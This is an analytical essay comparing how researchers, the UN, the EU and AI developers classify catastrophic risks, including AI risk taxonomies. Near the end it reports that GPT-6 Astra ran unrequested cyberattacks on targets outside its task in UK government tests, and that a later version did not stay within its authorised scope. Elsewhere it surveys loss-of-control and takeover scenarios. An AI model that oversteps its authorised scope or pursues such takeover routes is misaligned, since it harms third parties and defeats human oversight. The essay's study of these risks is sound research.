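The table covers eight scenarios: an asteroid impact, a giant eruption, a natural pandemic, an engineered pathogen, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, weaponised AI, and a sudden halt to geoengineering that had been cooling the planet, which would cause rapid warming. Asteroids, eruptions and nuclear wars threaten the food supply by reducing sunlight. Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, a review of lists of catastrophes, notes that the food system is especially vulnerable to many of these scenarios.

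*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that a very large volcanic eruption could reduce the food intake of 1 to 2.9 billion people, and that a nuclear winter could starve up to 5 billion. It puts the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or greater at one in six per century. But the last one, Tambora in 1815, caused famines but killed far less than a tenth of humanity, so an eruption of that size need not become a global catastrophe.

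Avin and colleagues suggest that governments consider ways of producing food without photosynthesis, such as growing edible bacteria on natural gas. They add that a measure's priority depends on its cost, its effectiveness and the likelihood of each catastrophe, as well as on how many catastrophes it would help in.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 2% chance this century of a nuclear war that blocks sunlight, a 0.5% chance of an equally bad eruption and a 0.01% chance of an equally bad asteroid impact. A food programme that saved half the victims of any of these disasters would be worth about as much as removing 1.26 percentage points of risk. Nuclear war alone accounts for 1 point of that, so including the other two raises the programme's value by only about a quarter. A treaty that halved the chance of nuclear war would remove 1 point of risk, and it would also reduce the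 danger to cities from the bombs themselves.

Avin and colleagues hoped that studying past collapses would help identify critical systems. Their example is Easter Island, where they say people cut down too many palms, damaged the ecosystem and ran out of food. A 2024 study of DNA from 15 of the island's past inhabitants found no sign that the population crashed before Europeans arrived. The story may still illustrate how one failure could lead to another, but it is poor evidence that this has happened.

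### Three defences against extinction

Anders Sandberg, who had sorted Dvorsky's list by kinds of danger, later worked with Cotton-Barratt and Daniel on a scheme based on how people could stop a disaster. Their paper, *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), covers only extinction risks. They point out that Avin and colleagues list 45 critical systems, whereas the paper's classes are meant to apply whichever system fails.

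"Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction" describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows enough people to survive and recover. A disaster must get past all three to cause extinction, so each risk is classified three times, once for each layer.

For prevention, what matters is how the risk begins. Natural risks, such as asteroids, have their own class. The rest depend on how many people are involved and whether they foresee or intend the harm:

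| | Unforeseen harm | Foreseen but unintended harm | Intended harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few people** | Unseen risk: an unprecedented physics experiment goes wrong | Accident risk: an engineered germ escapes | Malicious risk: terrorists release a germ |
| **Many people** | Latent risk: builders use asbestos before anyone knows it is harmful | Commons risk: countries fail to limit global warming | Conflict risk: countries go to war |

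The boundary between "few" and "many" is vague, somewhere around 100,000 to a million people, but the paper argues that most plausible risks involve far fewer people or far more. The classes suggest different kinds of prevention. For example, safety routines may prevent an accident but won't stop terrorists.

The paper classifies risks at the response stage by how their damage grows. A large asteroid does worldwide damage almost at once, so nobody can respond while the damage is still small. Other risks grow by "leverage": one or a few steps multiply the damage, as when a handful of officials can launch a nuclear arsenal. A "cascading" risk, such as an epidemic, grows through many smaller steps. If cases double every three days, acting nine days earlier means facing an eighth as many.

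For resilience, it asks how a global catastrophe could finish off the survivors:

| Class | How it causes extinction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity | It reaches everywhere people could live | A deadly burst of gamma rays from space |
| Vector | People carry it wherever they go | A disease that spreads for a long time before symptoms appear |
| Agency | Someone or something deliberately tries to reach everyone | A hostile machine intelligence |
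| Habitat | The environment can no longer support people | Many years without harvests |
| Capability | Society loses an ability it needs for long-term survival | A collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers |

Two nuclear wars can therefore belong to different classes. If a false alarm starts a war and the resulting nuclear winter ends farming, the risk begins as an accident risk and becomes a habitat risk. If a conventional war escalates to a deliberate nuclear attack and the survivors never rebuild, a conflict risk becomes a capability risk. Better warning systems might prevent the first war but not the second.

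### Multiplying the chances of failure

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues express the probability of extinction from a given risk as:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global if it happens, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

Suppose a certain kind of pandemic has a 20% chance of starting this century, a 50% chance of becoming a global catastrophe if it starts, and a 1% chance of causing extinction if it becomes one. The probability of extinction is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.1%. Lowering the last of the three chances by half a percentage point, to 0.5%, would halve the probability of extinction, while lowering the first by the same amount, to 19.5%, would hardly change it.

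Halving any of the three probabilities, however large or small, halves the chance of extinction, so the paper recommends asking how much it would cost to halve each one. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 100% because the damage is global from the start, and little can be done to reduce it, so it makes more sense to spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

If money is plentiful, the best plan usually includes all three defences, because the cheapest improvements to each run out. Suppose that, for each of the three probabilities, it costs $1 billion to halve it once and another $4 billion to halve it again. With $3 billion, we could halve all three, which would cut the chance of extinction to an eighth. Spending it all on one defence would only halve that chance. With just $1 billion, we could improve only one defence this much.

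Halving *c*, *g* or *e* is equally good by this formula only because it measures nothing but the risk of extinction. In the example, halving *c* or *g* would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe from 10% to 5%, which might save billions of lives. Halving *e*, perhaps by building remote shelters, would leave that chance at 10%. Anyone who cares about the people who would die in a catastrophe short of extinction therefore has a reason to favour prevention and response.

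The formula also doesn't show how a measure for one layer affects another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions that slow an epidemic but delay research on a treatment. They add that some events weaken the defences without threatening extinction. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened after a terrorist attack at another airport diverted planes to Tenerife in 1977. The diverted planes crowded the taxiways, so aircraft had to taxi along the runway, where two collided. A regional war could similarly make it harder for countries to cooperate against a pandemic.

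### Catastrophes with no single dangerous technology

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which also dates from 2018, go further. They argue that civilisation could collapse without any spectacular danger at all, and they write the risk as:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

These are three of UNDRR's components of risk. In an earthquake, they would be the shaking, the weakness of the buildings and their location in an earthquake zone. Nobody has units for measuring all three across a civilisation, so the formula can't produce a probability. But it does show why a small hazard might be enough to cause a catastrophe if the other two factors were large.

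For example, suppose most countries depend on a few staple crops and import much of their food. A crop disease causes a poor harvest, exporters keep their grain, and prices rise. People who already distrust their governments riot and ignore rationing, and the unrest stops lorries from delivering the remaining food. No one would put wheat, shipping or rationing on a list of technologies that should never be built, yet together they could cause a famine. This system is also tightly coupled, in Perrow's sense.

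Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise:

- **Ontological** vulnerabilities come from being human, such as our need for food and air.
- **Passive** ones come from doing nothing, such as having no defence against asteroids.
- **Active** ones come from doing something badly. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws, for example, left computer chips around the world open to attack.
- **Intentional** ones serve a purpose. A country that keeps missiles ready to launch at the first warning accepts a higher risk of accidental war to deter its enemies.

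The last three resemble the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention. Liu and colleagues sort exposure in a similar way. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the American government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, although the city remained unsafe even with better defences. People may have good reasons to live somewhere dangerous, such as their history or culture, so explaining the hazard again may change nothing.

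The paper warns that solving the best-known problems could give governments a false sense of security. A world that had defeated pandemics and prevented nuclear war might still collapse decades later because its ecosystems failed or its people stopped cooperating.

This is possible, but the evidence is thin. Historians have studied only regional collapses, and nobody knows whether a global civilisation would be more fragile or less. Trade can spread a shortage, but it can also bring food to a country whose harvest has failed.

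The classes are also hard to apply. Liu and colleagues list an AI with harmful goals as an intentional vulnerability, although its developers presumably would not want it to have those goals. They also list AI as an indirect exposure. They classify nuclear weapons as an intentional exposure, but the policy of launching them on warning as a vulnerability. Different people would probably sort such cases differently, so the scheme may fail the test of reliability.

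### Which hazards do experts expect to escalate?

In 2023 the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, a worldwide body of scientific organisations, published the results of a survey on which hazards could become global or existential catastrophes. Stauffer and colleagues sent it to specialists in expert groups linked to the UN office, and used 254 responses. The specialists considered the 302 hazards then on the office's list, which now has 282.

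The researchers ranked hazards by agreement among the people who answered about them. All 26 respondents who judged international armed conflict thought it could escalate, so agreement was 100%. Flash floods divided opinion, with 38 saying yes and 39 saying no. The researchers excluded any hazard with fewer than five responses. The ten with the most agreement were:

| Type | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Geological | Gases and fine particles from volcanoes |
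| Biological | Microbes that resist drugs, pandemics that kill many people, harmful blooms of algae |
| Technological | Nuclear weapons and the winter they could cause, radioactive substances, breakdowns of infrastructure, dangers from internet-connected devices |
| Social | Wars between countries, the damage that wars do to the environment |

Respondents also pointed out that the UN list had no entries for climate change or AI. The study treats both as processes that could create new hazards or make others worse. Climate change could damage food systems, for example, and AI could help someone design a pathogen.

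However, this method ranks hazards by the share of respondents who expected them to escalate, which doesn't measure severity. A hazard that five out of five people expected to escalate would rank above one that 90 out of 100 expected to. This may help explain why the top ten includes harmful algal blooms, which poison fish and shellfish, but not asteroids, which were also on the UN list. The survey is better evidence of what disaster specialists agree on than of which hazards are most likely to kill a tenth of humanity.

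The researchers then looked for characteristics that the escalating hazards share, so that governments could prepare for dangers nobody has listed yet. They found ten:

- They can grow exponentially and spread by themselves.
- They affect the whole world.
- They quickly cause deadly failures in other systems.
- They change economies and societies irreversibly.
- They overwhelm the usual means of response and recovery.
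- They erode trust and cooperation.
- They are uncertain and complex.
- They require governments to share responsibility.
- They often have technological origins.
- They are often new, or result from economic and technological development.

Unlike the researchers who scored 93 hazards in 1983, Stauffer and colleagues did not score each hazard on each characteristic. They mostly illustrate a characteristic with one or two examples. Volcanoes don't have a technological origin, and armed conflict isn't new, so the list describes what such hazards are often like but can't be used to identify one.

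The characteristics may still help people plan. The study recommends looking for "circuit-breakers", actions that stop a disaster from growing. For example, closing a wet market might stop one outbreak, while being able to trace infected people quickly could help with many. But the last two characteristics concern where a hazard comes from, so the study records origins as well as how disasters escalate.

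### When the technology still matters

Some safeguards work only if they target a particular technology. Inspectors trying to prevent nuclear war have to look for enriched uranium and plutonium. They can't work out which factories to visit from knowing that the war would ruin harvests. Companies that make DNA to order can likewise check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus, but these checks offer no protection against an asteroid.

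The people who devised these schemes largely accept this. Avin and colleagues consider six ways to reduce risk, including nuclear disarmament, asteroid deflection and limits on the spread of risky technologies. Liu and colleagues say that a few hazards are so extreme that people can only deal with them directly. If a physics experiment made this part of space uninhabitable, for example, better government would not help afterwards.

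Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a natural and an engineered pandemic could damage the same systems and spread in the same way, but that the best ways to prevent them might differ. In their scheme, a disaster's origin matters for prevention, while the way it grows and reaches people matters more for response and resilience. Classifying technologies therefore still seems useful for prevention.

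General preparations have limits as well. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different places could withstand seven kinds of catastrophe, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks, and concludes that nowhere is resilient against all of them. Australia does best across the scenarios in the literature, but even it would need trade and international cooperation. Isolation and self-sufficiency in food help, but the study finds that many such advantages conflict. For example, an island can keep out a disease by closing its ports, but may then run short of imported medicines and spare parts.

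General resilience may still be worth having. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation able to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage would have more resources, foresight and ability to cooperate when it faced a threat that could kill everyone. That would help particularly with technologies nobody has invented yet, because inspectors can't look for them.

### The four test technologies, and harms that break nothing

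The table uses the classifications that the schemes' authors give for engineered pathogens and AI, and applies their definitions to the rest.

| Technology | Avin and colleagues | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponised pathogens | Damage bodies; spread by copying themselves and through travel | Malicious, cascading, vector | A hazard; countries that keep them for deterrence create an intentional exposure |
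| Artificial superintelligence | Depends on what it attacks; could spread through computer networks | Unseen, leverage, agency | An intentional vulnerability and an indirect exposure |
| Mind-reading devices | No critical system need fail | Capability, but only in an extreme case | No clear class |
| Conscious machines | No critical system need fail | None | None |

Pathogens fit well because they spread in a familiar way and damage something that everyone needs. Superintelligence is harder to classify by the system it affects, because it could choose which system to attack and change its plan if people defended its first target. The "agency" class captures this difference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called the risk "unseen" in 2020 because they knew of no machine-learning method that could produce such behaviour. A catastrophe caused by developers who now build powerful AI after hearing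 the warnings would fit "accident" better.

A country that used mind-reading devices to arrest critics could still have plenty of food, good hospitals and a reliable power supply. This would not count as a catastrophe under Avin and colleagues' scheme, because no critical system would have failed. One could argue that people without private thoughts are not surviving "in their current form", but the scheme is built around the systems that keep people alive and has no obvious category for the loss of private thought.

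The device could fit into Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' scheme indirectly. One of their examples of a capability risk is a social structure that can't adapt to new circumstances. If nobody dared to criticise the government, society might fail to correct a fatal mistake centuries later. This argument resembles Sandberg's defence of autonomy as a way for societies to correct themselves, but under the scheme the loss of freedom counts only if it eventually leads to extinction.

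Lists of crises include such harms more easily than lists of critical systems do. Existential Crunch describes a study that used 1,714 documents and 54 interviews to identify 153 possible crises, including an established surveillance society and the loss of individual liberty. In another study, 32 scientists reduced 96 neglected global issues to 15, including surveillance states. One of their concerns was that people under constant surveillance would be less able to respond to other emergencies.

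The schemes don't cover a suffering machine even indirectly, because it could be in agony for 1,000 years without interrupting anyone's food or electricity. An artificial hell would even depend on critical systems to power its computers, so backup generators that kept hospitals running during a disaster could keep the hell running too.

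## Artificial intelligence as one technology with many kinds of danger

Drug companies use AI to predict which molecules will be poisonous so that chemists can avoid them. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had told such a system to look for poisons instead. It proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX, but the researchers did not make any of them.

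AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, because people can apply it to almost any task. Existing systems write letters, recognise faces, trade shares and steer drones. AI can therefore contribute to all three dangers that Sandberg found in Dvorsky's list. It does so in very different ways, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### One route to each danger

Only some of the steps by which AI could help cause mass death have been demonstrated. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a hypothetical case in which a company releases an AI tool for designing biological molecules, and an attacker uses it to design, produce and release a germ. When the paper appeared in September 2025, no one had credibly claimed that AI had suggested a new way to make a biological weapon. The worry was that AI would make the known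 steps easier, and studies found different results on how much chatbots helped. Urbina's experiment shows that AI can design poisons, but no known attacker has used AI to kill people on a large scale with a germ or a chemical.

AI already causes suffering. In 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to turn ordinary photographs of more than 20 girls into fake nude pictures, which they shared. A court later put 15 minors on probation. AI-caused suffering on a vast scale is still hypothetical, as is suffering by the machines themselves, since nobody knows whether they can have experiences.

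The best-documented large-scale harm is to autonomy. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published Chinese government documents about a police computer system in Xinjiang that combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones. In one week in June 2017, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant detention camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

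### Why the MIT repository has two classifications

Researchers have published dozens of lists of AI's dangers, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to combine in *The AI Risk Repository*. Their searches and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 documents. Software that learned from the team's choices ranked the most promising first, so people had to check only 7,945. The team read 91 in full, kept the 43 that proposed a general classification of AI risks, and recorded each risk as its source described it, with a page number.

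The first version of the collection, from August 2024, had about 770 categories of risk (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). It now has more than 1,700, from 74 frameworks (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). Many sources list the same danger, so these are not 1,700 separate dangers. For example, 59% of the documents in an earlier version mentioned loss of privacy.

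The team hoped to sort everything with one scheme but found that the sources categorized different things. Some used categories for how a danger arises, such as "Diffusion of responsibility". Others used categories for particular problems, such as "Noisy Training Data", which means that an AI system learned from data full of errors. The two kinds of category did not fit naturally in one list.

The repository therefore classifies each risk twice. The classification by cause, adapted from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, asks three questions:

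- Does a person or an AI system cause the harm?
- Is the harm an expected result of pursuing some goal?
- Does the risk arise before or after people start using the system?

The other classification, adapted from a list by researchers at DeepMind, groups 24 subdomains into seven domains: discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, people's relationships with AI, social and environmental harm, and failures of the AI system itself.

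Risks in the same domain can have different causes. The table shows the causes that the sources give for risks in four subdomains; the remaining descriptions are ambiguous or do not specify a cause.

| Subdomain | People cause it | AI causes it | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 76% | 15% | 85% | 1% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 9% | 72% | 50% | 13% |
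| Concentration of power | 72% | 4% | 38% | 28% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 29% | 26% | 16% | 39% |

Attacks are typically caused by users who intend harm, so controls on users are an obvious safeguard, but loss of autonomy has no typical cause. For example, a law against using AI to control people would not protect someone who gradually let an AI system make all their decisions.

The percentages are based on counts of descriptions in documents, so they don't measure how likely each harm is. They also depend on the sources' wording. If a source described a model as one that "generates" racist text, the team recorded AI as the cause, even if the writer would have blamed the developers.

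### Do people classify AI risks alike?

Slattery and colleagues give few figures on how often their reviewers agreed. Two members of the team separately judged whether 23 documents were relevant and agreed on 21. But only one person assigned each risk to its classes, so nobody knows whether a second person would have chosen the same ones.

A later project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), comes closer to a proper test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten real incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of the harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Ten incidents are too few for precise figures, but the reviewers disagreed even though they read the same reports.

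The tracker normally leaves this work to a language model. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk levels when the team compared them with the verdicts the reviewers reached after discussion. Clearer instructions brought one model, Claude Opus 4.6, up to the reviewers' original level of agreement. However, the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them.

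The word "catastrophic" can cover different kinds of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments continued on their current paths. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, such an outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so the ratings do not imply that each of the 18 risks could kill a million people.

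### Seven dimensions and six catastrophic risks

The 2025 paper on catastrophic AI risks describes each risk by its answers to seven questions instead of giving it a single class:

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to cause harm? |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful? |
| Entity | Do people act, does the AI act, or do both? |
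| Polarity | Does the harm come from one agent or from several interacting? |
| Linearity | Does one step lead directly to the next, or do effects feed back and multiply? |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved, or spread to others? |
| Order | Is it a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? |

Each kind of danger suggests different safeguards. If a model would cause harm only when someone deliberately misused it, its developer can check who the customers are. If the harm would come from many AI systems affecting one another, testing each one separately is not enough, and somebody has to map how they interact.

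The paper applies the questions to six risks and traces an example of each from its source to the harm:

| Risk | What happens | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | People misuse a capable model | Mass injury and death |
| Cyberattacks | People or AI systems attack computers | Damage to infrastructure, or international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | One superintelligent system carries out its plans | Human extinction |
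| Gradual loss of control | Many systems take over human work | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental harm | Data centres burn more fossil fuel | Faster climate change |
| Geopolitical conflict | Countries race to develop AI | War |

Gradual loss of control is a danger that can develop without a weapon or an attack. Companies build AI systems that can do many kinds of work, and employers adopt them, perhaps because they cost less than staff. More and more people then can't find paid work, until they can't afford what they need to live and have little influence over a society that no longer depends on them.

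This is hard to prevent at the beginning because customers want the same ability that causes the trouble. The paper therefore recommends later safeguards, such as managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's basic needs are met. Later safeguards might come too late to stop a sudden loss of control, so the paper recommends putting most safeguards against that danger in place before the system exists, including a halt to development if AI becomes dangerously good at automating AI research.

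The paper compares gradual loss of control to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Trading algorithms reacted to a large sale, and American share prices lost almost $1 trillion in value before rebounding, all within half an hour. The algorithms had taken years to spread through the market. The crash is a good example of automated systems failing together, but because prices recovered, it doesn't illustrate permanent loss of human control well.

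Some of the answers are doubtful. The paper classifies the reach of biological weapons as "internalized", which it defines as harm that mostly stays with those involved, but a pandemic would mainly kill bystanders. For gradual loss of control, the text and the summary table differ on two of the seven dimensions, competency and order.

The paper also says that surveillance by an authoritarian government has similar dimensions to an attack with chemical or biological weapons, because both involve people deliberately using a capable system. This comparison can help a developer decide which customers to refuse, but it leaves out the difference Sandberg's groups recorded, which is that such an attack kills people while surveillance takes away their freedom.

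### Who would intend the killing, and how it could fail to stop

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider only futures in which all or almost all humans are killed. They ask whether anyone intended to kill, and if so, who. They check five classes in order and stop at the first that fits:

1. Nobody intends to kill. Machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farms, and people starve.
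2. A state does. Two countries give drones fixed rules for retaliation, and a border incident grows into a world war.
3. An institution does. A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease and keeps the vaccine for its staff.
4. Individuals do. Terrorists rehearse their attack in a simulated world until it works.
5. An AI system does. Machines that no longer need people use them as raw material.

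A scenario counts as intentional if someone intended to kill at least some people. For example, a government might mean to destroy only an enemy army, but the war kills everyone. The rule resembles "transferred intent" in criminal law, under which someone who shoots at one person and kills another can still be guilty of murder.

The boundary can be hard to apply. In the story about starvation, machines kill human protesters "as pests" before most of the others die, so it is unclear whether that omnicide was unintentional. Assigning a scenario to the first category it matches can also hide a cause. If a government started a war and its AI systems then decided to kill the survivors, the scenario would be classed under states, and the classification would not show what the machines did.

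*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates how a disaster starts from how it ends. A disaster could start with an AI system whose goals differ from its designers', with people who misuse AI, with a badly run organisation, or with competition that rewards unsafe choices. It could end in extinction, permanent collapse or a permanent loss of human influence. Competition might lead to any of these outcomes, so we can't predict how a disaster would end just from how it starts.

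Barriers much like Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' three layers of defence lie between the two, and the paper requires separate evidence for each step past them. If a route had six steps, each with a 50% chance of following from the one before (an invented figure), the chance of completing it would be about 1.6%. Strong evidence for one step would therefore do little to show that the whole route is likely.

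The paper gives no probabilities of its own. It defines a "capability–control gap" as what AI systems can do minus society's ability to control them, but neither quantity has a unit, so nobody can calculate the difference. The scheme is more useful for finding missing steps in an argument than for ranking dangers.

Critch and Tsimerman have no class for a permanent dictatorship, because its subjects stay alive. The 2026 paper would count such a dictatorship as an ending if people lost all realistic means of regaining influence. Neither work has a class for extreme suffering. If a machine kept everybody alive in agony, the 2026 paper's classification would cover only their powerlessness.

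### The EU's four systemic risks

Some AI classifications create legal duties. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses one. In 2025 the EU published a code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply to everyone who sells such models in the EU.

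Developers who follow the code must always examine four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort the beliefs of large populations.

For each risk on the list, providers have to assess the model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office before release. The list includes both mass death and autonomy. It also mixes different kinds of things, because manipulation is a use of AI, while loss of control is a situation that could lead to almost any harm.

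### Developers' thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

AI developers have their own classes, based on what a model can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reached "High" if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. For example, a model would be Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

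A model rated High needed safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needed them during development. For a Critical model, OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later.

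Astra's class affected who could use which parts of it, but did not keep it off the market. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking. OpenAI decides both which class a model belongs to and what the class requires, whereas under the AI Act the European Commission can fine a developer that fails in its duties.

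Restricting who can use a model would stop criminals from using it to hack, but it would not stop the model from launching attacks nobody requested. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same hacking ability could therefore serve a criminal or lead to a loss of control.

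OpenAI later shelved the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says this was because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A threshold for ability does not measure this kind of behaviour.

### The harms that developers do not track

For an ability to be tracked under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the harm it could cause had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These conditions suit pathogens and cyberattacks better than a slow loss of human autonomy, which would be hard to measure and might never kill anyone.

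The 2025 version also stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Fortune that this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A few months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The developers could all study the same evidence, so they differed at least partly because of what they thought such a framework was for.

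The EU's code prompted a similar dispute. Civil-society groups, including CDT Europe, objected when a draft moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one. The case for moving it is that the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate too. The critics worried that developers would ignore the optional risks. The final code suggests that developers consider other risks, including concentration of power, privacy and "non-human welfare".

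AI laws and policies have similar gaps. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to compare a large collection of them with the repository's 24 subdomains. The subdomains that the fewest documents covered included concentration of power, and AI welfare and rights. Only 3% of the repository's own sources mentioned AI welfare.

It makes sense to keep a list of tracked abilities short, because testers have limited time and a threshold that nobody can measure can't trigger anything. But slow harms can also be irreversible. Critch and Tsimerman cite the argument of Jan Kulveit and colleagues that people might gradually lose control of politics, the economy and culture. That could happen without any single model crossing a threshold.

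### Can superintelligence be one entry on a list?

The table puts the four test technologies into these schemes.

| Technology | MIT repository | Six catastrophic risks | Omnicidal futures | EU code's four risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponised pathogens | Weapons and mass harm, if AI helps | Biological weapons | A possible weapon in any intentional class | Biological weapons |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, and possibly many others | Sudden loss of control | Possible in all five classes | Loss of control, and possibly all the others |
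| Mind-reading devices | Privacy or surveillance | None, but AI surveillance is described as similar to the weapons risk | None | None |
| Conscious machines | AI welfare and rights | None | None | None |

Pathogens and mind-reading devices appear here only because AI could help to design a germ or decode a brain signal. Superintelligence, by contrast, fits nearly every category. It could make a pathogen, run surveillance or simulate a hell, so it overlaps with other entries on Dvorsky's list. We therefore learn very little about what would go wrong when a danger is classed as superintelligence.

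A list of things that nobody should build has a different purpose. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Its supporters didn't need to agree on which disaster to expect. If a system might cause any of them and nobody could control it afterwards, the decision whether to build it would be the same for each disaster, so the list would need only one entry for that system.

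The entry would still need a workable boundary. A system can be dangerous long before it counts as a superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence alone would permit some dangerous systems. Astra reached OpenAI's highest class for one ability, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that more limited systems could also be hard to control if people used them widely enough or let them make important decisions.

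A list of technologies to ban can therefore include "artificial superintelligence" as a single entry, as long as it has all three of Sandberg's labels and less capable AI has its own entries. "Artificial intelligence" is too broad for a single entry because it would cover both the police system in Xinjiang and the software that lets Casey Harrell speak.
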